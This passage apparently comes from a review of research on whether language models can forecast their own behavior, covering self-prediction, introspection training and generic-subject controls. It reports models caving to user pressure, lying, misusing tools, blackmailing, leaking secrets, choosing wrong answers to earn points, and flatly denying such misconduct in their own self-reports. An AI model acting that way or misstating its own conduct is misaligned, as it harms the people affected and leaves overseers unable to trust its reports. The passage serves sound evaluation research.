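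Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these difficulties because both sides use the same unit. A narrow range of models would also have lowered the agreement between Contreras's human raters and judge models, yet that agreement was .51 on the same 25 models whose self-reports reached .09. For guardedness, no plausible correction for range would turn −.14 into a useful forecast, although with 25 models a modest positive correlation remains possible. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the judges could barely tell a preferred outcome from a dispreferred one but easily detected the effect of a sentence or two of encouragement. Han's persona prompt changed the models' questionnaire answers far more than their behavior.

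The studies also agree that a model can describe itself very consistently but inaccurately. Contreras's scales pass every usual check of internal reliability, and the models' scores hardly changed between the first and last 15 runs (correlations of at least .965). In people, stability is a good sign, because a stable intention has usually lasted through temptation and second thoughts. A model answering the same questionnaire in 30 new conversations faces no such test. It runs the same weights on nearly the same text each time, so its repeated answers are mostly evidence about how it answers that questionnaire.

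## Does it help that the statement and the action come from the same network?

In Contreras's data, models' questionnaire answers agreed poorly with their actions. This is a little surprising because the same weights produce both, and one could reasonably argue that a single network should forecast its own conduct better than a person can.

### The common-cause argument

Whether a model admits a mistake or hides it depends on its weights and the text it is reading. The same weights produce its answer when someone asks whether it would admit a mistake. Because the statement and the action share this cause, they tend to be correlated.

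The network still needs some way of using that cause when it answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it could use self-simulation, which means running part of the computation that the question is about. A network processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Suppose someone asks a model what the second character of its reply would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". The earlier layers could arrive at the word the model would have written, "Fuji", and the later layers could pick out the "u".

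People can simulate themselves only roughly. A nurse who predicts at breakfast how patient she will be at the end of a double shift cannot make herself exhausted to find out. A model does not change condition in this way, and a question about how it would act can include the full text of the situation. If models do simulate themselves, they should predict their own behavior better than people predict theirs, and judging them by human base rates would overstate how unreliable their predictions are.

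Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could simulate itself without monitoring its own internal states. It would process the quoted prompt in the ordinary way and then report a feature of the result. The distinction matters for whether models can introspect, but an accurate simulation is as useful for forecasting as accurate self-knowledge.

The argument is weak where it moves from shared weights to shared computation. A large network has billions of weights, and any one token depends much more on some of them than on others. A tendency could depend on weights that affect the model's choices but contribute nothing to its descriptions of them, so those descriptions could be wrong even though the same network produces both.

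Another problem is that the argument seems to apply to people too. A person's words and actions come from a single brain, yet none of the stocking shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings. The human figures, including the .47 for intentions, already reflect whatever a single brain contributes to self-knowledge. A model has an advantage only if its reports and actions share more than a person's do. The best candidate for what more they share is the situation itself, which a question can reproduce almost word for word for a model.

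That advantage is greatest when the act is a short reply to a short text. A model that spends two hours repairing a program responds to hundreds of error messages, which nobody can include in a question beforehand because they don't exist yet. A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can draft the reply and then describe the draft, which is easier than simulating the reply inside its layers. The description is likely to be accurate, but anyone who can ask the model for such a draft can also give it the task and look at what it does.

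### Comparing a model with an outsider

An accurate self-report does not show that the shared network helped, because the model might have worked out the answer from general knowledge. The common-cause argument requires the speaker to have privileged access to itself. Researchers usually test for this by giving an outsider the same evidence as the speaker and checking which of them predicts the speaker better, much as Nisbett and Bellows compared students' self-reports with other students' guesses.

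Binder and colleagues applied this test to models. They fine-tuned (further trained) one model on 30,000 questions about its own behavior. Each question quoted a prompt and asked for some property of the model's reply, such as its second character, whether the number it gave would be even, or whether it would pick the wealth-seeking option. Asking for the whole reply would have been too easy, since the model could have simply responded to the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of questions about the *first* model's behavior, and tested both on sets of prompts kept out of training. Neither model could write out reasoning before answering.

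Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, about 17 points more often than GPT-4o, the more capable model, which predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so the result does not come from one of them being the better forecaster. Extra training data barely helped GPT-4o predict Llama's behavior, and its accuracy leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, predicted its own behavior only 0.8 points better than outsiders did.

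In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where the behavior had changed, GPT-4o's self-predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. This is probably the study's best evidence that the self-predictions and the behavior have a common cause, because a memorized self-description would have kept matching the old behavior.

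However, the models predicted their own behavior poorly before the fine-tuning. They did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question would, and only GPT-4o did slightly better. Their statements and actions came from the same network then too. Sharing a network may therefore make it possible to train a model to predict itself, but it did not make these models good at it without that training, and people normally use assistants that have not had it.

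The advantage also disappeared on the question closest to the behavior people want to forecast. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would give way to pressure from a user, for example by changing an answer when the user asks "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, slightly below GPT-4o's 76.5% accuracy in predicting Llama's. Both did much better than the 50% baseline, so this behavior is fairly predictable. Models also failed to beat simple guessing on properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Self-simulation would explain the failure on long replies, since one pass through the layers might be enough to work out a word but not a whole review.

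### Do ordinary models have an advantage?

The models in Binder's study are now old, and later researchers have asked whether the advantage appears without special training. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models without fine-tuning. They measured each model's preference between two sentences, or two continuations of a text, in two ways. They measured it directly from the probability the network assigned to each option, and they also asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

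Song and colleagues also objected that, in Binder's design, GPT-4o might predict Llama badly because the two networks are very different, and not because Llama has access to anything private. They therefore compared each model with others of varying similarity, including versions of the same model whose training had started from different random weights. After accounting for similarity, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's answers did.

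This control may be too strict. Let *D* be a model's direct preferences and *M* its preferences as stated in answers, and suppose that model A's answers are simply its own direct preferences plus some unrelated noise. The correlation of A's answers with model B's direct preferences is then

$$r(M_A, D_B) = r(M_A, D_A)\times r(D_A, D_B)$$

The last term is the similarity of the two models. Nothing else in the formula changes when B is A itself, so controlling for similarity would hide even a perfect self-simulator. The low correlations are harder to explain away. For a good self-simulator, *r*(*M*<sub>A</sub>, *D*<sub>A</sub>) should be close to 1, but in the grammar experiment it never exceeded .25. However, most people would take a question about which sentence is better English as a question about English, not as a request for the model to forecast its own behavior. A model could answer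 it correctly even where its own probabilities are odd.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked at explanations instead. They asked 18 recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted how the same model would judge a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

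$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

A score of 1 means that the explanation makes prediction perfect, and a score below 0 means that it misleads. The models scored between .11 and .37, so their explanations helped predict what they would do next.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by another family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on this scale, but the substitutes gave 88–95% of the same benefit. Judging by the study's overall figures, using a model's own explanation adds about 0.5 to 1.5 points of accuracy. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning that most of these models write before answering, which the substitute models did not see. That cannot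 explain the 1.7 points for the Gemma models, which do not write out such reasoning. Song's objection about similarity also applies here, because all the substitutes came from different families.

Explanations can also make forecasts worse. Between about 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, facing a dilemma in which a car would kill four men unless it swerved into four women, chose not to swerve and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although its stated principle implied that it would not.

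The most favorable result for untrained models comes from *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The study gave about ten models tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own reply, or recognizing which of several similar prompts had led to a text. On average, the models did better on themselves than other models did on them (*p* = .021). The study did not control for similarity between models, so the other models may again have done worse because they differed from the model they were judging.

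One of their tasks is close to a real forecast. The models read ethical dilemmas and predicted, without reasoning, which option they would choose after reasoning step by step. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. That might reflect self-simulation, but asking a model to predict a considered judgment could also just make its probabilities less extreme, which alone can improve this kind of score.

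In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a given change to a prompt would alter their behavior. They checked the answers against how the models had responded to realistic prompts, many of them from real conversations. In one case, a model misread a short program and gave the wrong range for its random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 such questions about themselves, and trained each of them on the same number about the other. Each model answered questions about the other as well as the other answered them about itself.

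These are small models, and the result conflicts with an earlier one. Karvonen and colleagues report that Li, Guo and others found privileged access in the same pair of models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues are not sure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can use any private information, which would take longer when the questions are more varied.

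The same study also gives figures that convert directly into likelihood ratios. In one test, Qwen3-8B agreed with a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In another, it chose the answer suggested by a cue in a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model that had read the same conversation, were each asked whether Qwen3-8B would have answered differently without the opinion or cue. The table shows how often each model said yes when the true answer was yes and when it was no.

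| Who answers about Qwen3-8B | User's opinion: yes when true / when false | Likelihood ratio | Planted cue: yes when true / when false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 100% / 100% | 1.0 | 99% / 99% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% / 9% | 9.1 | 83% / 53% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% / 12% | 5.6 | 75% / 10% | 7.5 |

Without special training, the model's self-report was uninformative because it answered yes to practically everything. A person's stated intention, with a ratio of 2 to 3, is a better forecast. The outsider gave useful answers without access to the network. A Qwen model about fifty times larger almost always answered no. It answered yes to the cue question in 19% of the cases where yes was correct and 1% of the cases where it was wrong, but with 150 cases of each kind, the 1% is only one or two answers.

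An outsider can be something simpler than a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined two experiments in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations, the numbers inside the network while it runs. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The information needed to predict the labels was therefore available in the text, without access to the network's activations.

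Similarly, in *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted their own behavior better after reading a record of it, but a single outside model that read the same records did better still (an average correlation of .28, against .19 for the models themselves). *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes another group's study, which asked models to infer their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick tokens, from text they had just written. An outside model given the same text did equally well. This result is only weak evidence against privileged access, though, because the program that picks the tokens applies the temperature after the network has run, so the network has no internal trace of the setting to report. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions but is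 neither universal nor reliable.

Only Binder's trained models have shown a large advantage in predicting themselves, and the behavior they predicted was a word or a character long. In most tests of whether a model would give in to a user or react to a change in a prompt, the advantage was about zero or a percentage point or so of accuracy. People probably have some advantage in predicting themselves too. In Epley and Dunning's later work, self-predictions identified who would act more generously better than predictions about others did, although the outsiders presumably had less information. The shared network is therefore a weak reason to think that human base rates overstate a model's unreliability.

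### Preferences a network can act on but not report

An ordinary model's reports of its preferences are hard to check, because researchers know those preferences only from what the model says and does. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to choose according to randomly generated preferences, then asking the models to describe them. Because the preferences were random, the models could not guess them from common sense. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, the models described them accurately, but may have been drawing on stored facts about themselves rather than observing the decision as it happened.

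Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same design to find out when in training such reports become accurate, and what changes inside the network when they do. They invented 100 characters, each with preferences about one kind of object. Gregor Samsa, for instance, had to choose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. A character's preferences consisted of five random weights, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>5</sub>, on a scale from −100 to 100. The character's liking for an object with attributes *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>5</sub> was

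$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, so dollars and decibels count equally. A character with −100 on noise and −20 on price would usually take the quieter machine even if it cost more.

The training examples showed only pairs of objects and the character's choice between them, not the weights. Afterward, the researchers calculated which weights best explained the model's choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to state the weights. The correlation between the model's choices and the intended preferences gives its *decision performance*, or how well it learned the task. The correlation between its choices and its stated weights gives its *faithfulness*, or how well its reports describe its own behavior.

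After 1,000 steps of training, the main model, Qwen3-32B, scored .82 on decision performance but only .25 on faithfulness, so it was acting on preferences that it mostly could not describe. After 3,000 steps, decision performance was .92 and faithfulness was .83, even though nobody had trained the model to report anything.

Smaller models never got past that stage. Qwen3 models of every size learned to make the right choices, with decision performance of about .9, but only the 32B model's reports became accurate again. Most sizes had shown some faithfulness before the training, perhaps because a model's ordinary choices and reports both follow common sense. The 4B and 8B models ended with clearly negative faithfulness, which the researchers cannot fully explain. To predict these models' choices, an observer would have had to assume roughly the opposite of what they reported.

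#### Where the preference sits in the network

The difference seems to lie in where the network stores the preference. Atkinson and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to every layer, so whatever the model had learned about the characters had to be in the adapter. They then removed the adapter one layer at a time to see when the choices and reports broke down. In the model with accurate reports, this happened five or six layers earlier than in the model with inaccurate ones. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words already exist before this training and can use a preference only if it is available early enough. A preference that enters the computation later can still affect the choice between A and B, but not the description.

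The researchers tested this by controlling which layers could learn the preference. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and its reports were inaccurate when they trained an adapter on all 40. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers did not help, with faithfulness about zero or negative, so the smaller number of trained weights does not explain the improvement. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of two checkpoints, because the checkpoints also differ in how much training they had.

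The researchers also measured how much of the computation the two tasks shared. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on a new character. One adapter in each pair sat on top of the early, inaccurate version of the model and the other on the later, accurate version, and both chose well. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to making choices and to describing them. They compared the two sets of contributions on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. The average similarity was .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones (95% interval for the difference, .16 to .36). Reports depended most on layer 38 in both versions. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

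These contribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching parts off. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how well it still did the other task. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of their behavior.

So the same weights can produce both the act and the report without the report depending on what guides the act, which means the common-cause argument doesn't hold in general. The experiment still gives it some support, because the accurate reports emerged from training on choices alone and came with more shared computation. A network can learn to describe its preferences without anyone teaching it to, at least when it is large enough and the preference ends up in the right layers.

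#### Grounded reports and accurate ones

Atkinson and colleagues distinguish a faithful report, which matches the behavior, from a grounded report, which results from the process that produces the behavior. A report can be faithful without being grounded. For example, a model might have learned to be cautious from one set of examples and to call itself cautious from another. Its forecasts would be correct until something changed its caution without changing its self-description. Grounding therefore makes a forecast likely to stay accurate when the behavior changes, as GPT-4o's predictions partly did in Binder's second experiment.

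Their similarity measure might one day identify grounded reports even when nobody can check the content, but it cannot yet do this for a single model. The scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped, and some accurate reporters with low similarity may have been right for the wrong reasons. The researchers had also picked pairs with a sharp contrast in faithfulness, although the difference remained in a smaller sample without that selection (.21). Across the 100 characters within one model, similarity was only weakly related to faithfulness (*r* = .20, interval .01 to .38).

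The setting is also much simpler than ordinary conduct. Five numbers describe each preference completely, the attributes do not interact, and the model chooses for a fictional character rather than itself. Training with small adapters may store information differently from full training. The delay between learning to choose and learning to report did not appear in Gemma-4, a second family of models. There, either the two abilities improved together or the reports stayed inaccurate. Still, several Gemma-4 versions also chose well and reported badly, so that gap is not limited to one family.

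Written reasoning may close some of the gap. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. They ran this only once and did not investigate the cause. The model may work through a few imagined choices in writing and infer the weights from them, which would let it use information that it cannot report directly. The assistants most people now use often reason this way, so their reports may be more accurate than the figures without reasoning suggest.

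A developer who has just fine-tuned a model should be more cautious about relying on its self-reports. If the new behavior resembles the Qwen preferences at 1,000 steps, the model may already follow the new training in nearly everything it does while its reports remain mostly wrong. A developer who relied on human base rates would then underestimate how unreliable the model's reports are about the newly trained behavior. Testing that behavior directly would be much safer than asking the model about it.

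## Is the answer about this model, or about AI assistants in general?

A coding assistant could correctly forecast that it will tell its user when it cannot get a program to work, without using any information specific to itself. If most AI assistants admit failure in that situation, a model trained on many descriptions of them could be describing the usual one. A researcher can check for this by asking the model the same question about AI assistants in general. If the general answer forecasts the model's behavior equally well, there is no sign that its answer about itself drew on anything specific to the model. Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar used this check, called a generic-subject control, throughout *Strangers to Themselves*.

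They measured the behavior of nine models in nine evaluations. Six models were small or mid-sized. They ran the other three, the more capable Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without written reasoning, which made twelve entries in all, from six labs. Five evaluations used short exchanges or single decisions, and covered factual accuracy, giving in to a user, bias in decisions about loans and parole, lying under pressure, and choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. The other four tested agents, which are models that act through software tools. Two of these were scored from the same episodes, in which the model worked for an airline and dealt with customers who demanded changes that the airline's rules forbade.

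### Predicting when a model will give in

The sycophancy evaluation illustrates what the models had to predict. A model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects. When it answers correctly, the user insists that a different option is right. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. For example, if a model abandoned 10% of its correct answers in astronomy and 40% in law, a good forecast would predict a higher rate for law. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects.

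Blandfort and Pawar described this situation to Llama 3.3 70B and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. It answered 0 for every subject. A constant forecast cannot rank the subjects, so they scored it as zero. They then showed the model the actual questions and the user's objections, and had it predict its response to each one. These predictions, averaged by subject, correlated .20 with the measured rates. The other models' average rates, computed without asking Llama anything, correlated .37 with Llama's.

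Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling for every pairing of a model with an evaluation, as Contreras did for human ratings. They dropped 15 of the 108 pairings, six because the measurements were too noisy and nine because the model never showed the behavior being measured. They chose the wording of their questions using one part of the data, wrote down their predictions, and then scored the remaining part once. Nine of the 13 predictions held, one held in part, and three failed.

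| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description | .04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | .16 |
| Its answer about itself, after reading the exact test items | .24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after reading the same items | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after reading the same items | .35 |
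| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

Reading the test items improved the forecasts a good deal, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI assistants in general did not. The interval for the difference between the question about the model itself (.24) and the general question (.28) runs from −.10 to .03, so if asking about the model itself has any advantage, it is probably very small. The general question's higher figure isn't meaningful either, because it comes from the evaluation of tool misuse under pressure, where the models mostly denied that they would misbehave (.06 for the question about the model itself, .43 for the general one). A simple average over the other eight evaluations is about .26 for both questions.

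The .35 for other models' answers comes from averaging about ten models' answers. Averaging removes noise, so the figure makes self-knowledge look worse than it is. Under the first section's formula for averaging many acts, the average of ten forecasts would correlate .34 with the behavior if each forecast correlated .25 with the behavior and .50 with the other forecasts. A fairer test compares one model's answers with one model's behavior at a time. In that test, models' answers correlated .27 with their own behavior and .25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of .02.

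In a smaller test, Blandfort and Pawar asked six models to predict one another's accuracy by name across academic subjects. Models predicted themselves about as well as they predicted the others (.16 and .15). All five other models predicted Llama 3.3 better than it predicted itself.

The general question still described the situation to the model as "you", so the model might have imagined its own response and reported that as the general one. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person. The two questions still predicted behavior about equally well, with .37 for the model itself and .38 for AI agents in general when the models saw the test items. Yet the two sets of answers differed, correlating only .43 across conditions with the original wording. If the model had drawn on self-knowledge to answer the question about itself, these differences should have tracked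 the ways in which it differs from other models, but they did not.

### How much was there to know?

If all models behaved identically, a description of AI assistants in general would be a perfect description of each one, and a test like this could not detect self-knowledge. So it matters how much the models differed. Let *r*<sub>pool</sub> be the correlation between one model's rates and the average rates of the others, and *c* the noise ceiling. The share of the model's measurable variation that the others do not account for is

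$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

With *r*<sub>pool</sub> = .60 and *c* = .90, for example, the share is .56. In the study it ranged from about .04 for factual accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, to about .97 for breaking the airline's rules. It was about .10 for choosing wrong answers to earn points. The absence of self-knowledge therefore means little for factual accuracy and for choosing wrong answers, because there was hardly anything model-specific to know.

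The bias evaluation is more informative because about three quarters of its measurable variation was specific to the model, and each correlation covered 33 combinations of decision type and applicant. The question about the model itself and the question about AI agents in general both had correlations of .26. In the airline evaluations, the question about the model itself did better (.11 versus −.09 for breaking rules, and .22 versus .02 for handing the customer to a human). Self-knowledge would produce this pattern, but each of these correlations covers only seven tasks, and other models' answers about *themselves* did about as well or better (.24 and .21). The small number of tasks also makes the .97 a rough figure. It is an upper limit as well, since a model may have stable tendencies it cannot report.

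A more direct approach is to ask about choices that general knowledge cannot settle. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally applicable decision rules they would use, and every model did only slightly better than chance. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in their newer and larger models. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between self-description and behavior was .02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones, with an interval from −.12 to .17, so a real gain is still possible. Across the twelve entries, more capable models tended to describe themselves better (*r* = .48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance (*p* ≈ .12). Written reasoning improved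 forecasts for two of the three frontier models, but it also improved their answers about AI agents in general.

Other models' behavior predicted a model's own at .53, so measuring similar models may be an easy substitute for asking the model itself. This worked where models are alike (.83 for accuracy, .89 for choosing wrong answers for points) but failed for breaking the airline's rules (−.09). Testing the model itself on newly written scenarios predicted its behavior surprisingly poorly, at .14 on average. The exception was a set of scenarios in which an agent could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. For that set, new scenarios written from a short description predicted behavior better than any other method (.56). Scenarios that closely imitated the original material did worse (.27), because they copied its format but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave.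 A developer who tests a model instead of asking it needs to recreate that pressure.

### The flattering shift

The word "you" changed the answers but did not make them more accurate. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, models' estimates of their own rate were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). The gap was still 9 points after the models had read the test items. For factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher, so they were not just giving low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, but they had correctly predicted beforehand that self-reports would fall below the measured rates.

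The table shows the average error in each forecast, in percentage points. A negative number means that the models predicted less misbehavior than occurred.

| Behavior | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | −33 | −17 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
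| Giving in to a user | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |

Asking the model about AI agents in general therefore removes only part of the understatement for the worst behaviors. For choosing wrong answers, the general question greatly overstates the problem, while the self-report is almost exactly right on average. Over all nine evaluations, the general question made the errors less one-sided but not smaller. The typical error was 27 points for AI agents in general and 25 for the model itself.

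When asked about their own tool misuse, all the models in the study gave nearly the same flat denial, so the likelihood ratio of "I would not" was about 1. The general question still drew graded answers, with a correlation of .26. The models apparently had some information about which situations lead to misuse but did not use it when asked about themselves.

Describing the behavior more explicitly made the denials stronger. When Blandfort and Pawar told models exactly how they would measure choosing wrong answers for points, one Gemini model's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%. They also tried a survey technique in which respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, so they can admit to something without saying so directly. The researcher then compares the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item, but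 the technique recovered no signal here. Rewriting the question in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, worked for one model on one evaluation and failed for the others.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports a similar gap between self-report and behavior for altruism. Across 24 models, self-ratings on an altruism scale averaged 77.5%, but the models acted altruistically in an average of 65.6% of choices. For 18 of them, the self-rating was at least five points higher than the rate of altruistic choices. The gap alone does not show whether models overrate themselves in particular or AI assistants in general, so the generic-subject control is useful here too.

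The favorable treatment may not depend on any knowledge of the particular model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when models were told either their true identity or a false one, their preferences consistently followed the identity they were given. If the shift in self-reports works the same way, it applies to whichever identity the model takes "you" to refer to.

Some self-reports show less sign of flattery. Mayne and colleagues tested which details of a case were associated with misleading explanations. When models judged whether someone had a high income, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the next case differed in education, and 1.25 times if it differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race and age had no effect, although an assistant would look worst admitting to those influences. The errors look more like difficulty explaining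 a complicated judgment than concealment.

### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training does not reward a model for knowing how often it does things, so Blandfort and Pawar tried teaching this to four models, using yes/no questions about an AI's behavior in 151 categories. They measured how often each model answered yes in each category, then trained it on examples that showed a few questions and asked how many times out of 100 it would answer yes to others like them. The correct answer was the model's own measured rate.

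The test used each model's tendency to say yes regardless of what yes would mean, because this tendency differs between models far more than their overall agreement does. Self-predictions improved for all four models on 40 categories kept out of training. The correlation between Gemma's self-predictions and its behavior rose from .76 to .95, and DeepSeek's rose from −.17 to .72.

The difficulty is that the training also changed how the models answered the questions. Write *B*(*M*) for the behavior of a model *M*, and *T*(*b*) for the model that results from training the original on a record *b*. One round of training turns the original model *M*<sub>0</sub> into

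$$M_1 = T(B(M_0))$$

The new model has learned to describe *B*(*M*<sub>0</sub>), but it behaves according to *B*(*M*<sub>1</sub>). Its description is right only to the extent that the two agree. The developer can measure the new behavior and train again, but this may change the behavior again. The process has succeeded when it reaches a model whose own record, used for training, produces a model that behaves the same way:

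$$B(T(B(M))) = B(M)$$

Repeated rounds of training may not make a model's predictions match its behavior, and the study ran only one round. The tendency to say yes changed by .04 for DeepSeek, .05 for Gemma, .12 for Qwen, and .27 for Llama. Qwen's predictions after training correlated more strongly with its old behavior (.95) than with its new behavior (.85), as expected if it had learned to describe how it behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar describe Llama in the same way, but the correlations they report for it show the opposite pattern (.74 for the old behavior and .93 for the new). The evidence that behavior changed is therefore stronger than the evidence about how the change affected the accuracy of the predictions.

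Training can also make a model seem to know itself better just by making it easier to predict. After training, the correlation between Llama's answers about its own bias and its behavior rose by .22. But the other models' measured behavior also predicted Llama's better, by .13, because the training had made Llama more typical. Only the remaining .09 could reflect self-knowledge. The same subtraction left .29 for Gemma, .14 for DeepSeek and .07 for Qwen. These gains were mostly limited to the bias evaluation, with no consistent improvement on sycophancy or accuracy.

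Self-prediction carried over to new material better in Karvonen and colleagues' work, where models also improved on prompts from a source that wasn't in the training data. However, the researchers asked only about changes to particular prompts, never about how a model tends to behave across many prompts.

### One response, or a rate across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar think this difference explains why Binder's models could learn to predict themselves and theirs mostly could not. They trained Llama and a Qwen model as Binder did, to predict properties of their next reply, such as its second word. Accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama and from 34.2% to 70.2% for the Qwen model. But Llama's descriptions of its general behavior hardly changed, with the average correlation going from .18 to .19, while the Qwen model's went from .13 to .20.

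Their explanation is that the network computes a property of its next reply while it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. But a rate, such as "I give in to 30% of users who object", describes what the network does over hundreds of separate runs and is not present in any single one. Training can make the model memorize the number for a particular kind of question, but the number will not extend to other kinds or update when the behavior changes.

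Naphade and colleagues provide some support for the first half of this account. They trained Qwen3-8B to give randomly chosen words as the first or second word of its reply to certain prompts. The model then became better at answering questions about what its first or second word would be, although it had never trained on those questions. It may have learned to associate each prompt with a word, which would be enough to forecast a single reply but would not help it forecast a rate.

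The account explains the failure of abstract questions better than it explains the other results. When the models read the test items, they predicted one response at a time and the researchers averaged the predictions, so no model had to know its overall rate. If models can simulate their own next response, these predictions should have beaten the ones about AI agents in general, but they didn't. Even the Llama model that had become good at predicting its next reply improved only from .45 to .50 when it predicted its behavior from the items, and the Qwen model improved only from .23 to .24. Predicting the second word of its own reply may be much easier for a model than predicting whether it will abandon a correct answer after an objection. Blandfort and Pawar present their account as a hypothesis and suggest looking inside the network for a trace of the model's own rates.

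### Does anything specific to the model remain?

Blandfort and Pawar found a small correlation between models' forecasts and their behavior after removing from both the part predictable from other models' behavior. When models answered after reading the test items, this partial correlation was .12 (interval .05 to .20), and it was positive in 52 of 87 pairings. It came mainly from the bias and sycophancy evaluations. When models answered from a description, the partial correlation was .04, indistinguishable from zero.

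A correlation of .12 explains about 1.4% of the remaining variation. Even that may not reflect self-knowledge, since a model that interprets the items more skillfully than the others would also do better on this measure, even if it was thinking about assistants in general. On sycophancy, some models' answers were reliably backward. These models rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most. When the researchers used a model's measured behavior in some subjects to decide whether to reverse its answers in others, the correlation for one method of questioning rose from .23 to .35. So the answers contained information about the model, but only someone who had already tested it could use them.

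The evidence is weaker for agents. In those evaluations, the model usually saw only the opening of a long interaction, so a poor forecast may reflect how hard it is to predict what a customer will say ten messages later, which people would struggle with too. The blackmail scenarios are an exception because the models read all the instructions and emails they would face when acting. They still almost always put their own chance of misconduct near 0.

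The published intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if each pairing of a model with an evaluation were a separate observation, but the 93 pairings come from only nine sets of weights and nine evaluations, and results from the same model with and without reasoning are hardly independent. The study could have missed a modest self-advantage, though it is unlikely to have missed a large one.

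Models may also have recognized some evaluations as tests, which the study could not detect. If that made them behave better, they misbehave more often in ordinary use than the study measured, and their denials are even less accurate. But a model that takes a blackmail scenario for fiction might play along, even though it would never blackmail anyone in real use. Its answer that it would not blackmail anyone would then predict its real behavior better than the study suggests.

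### Are people any different?

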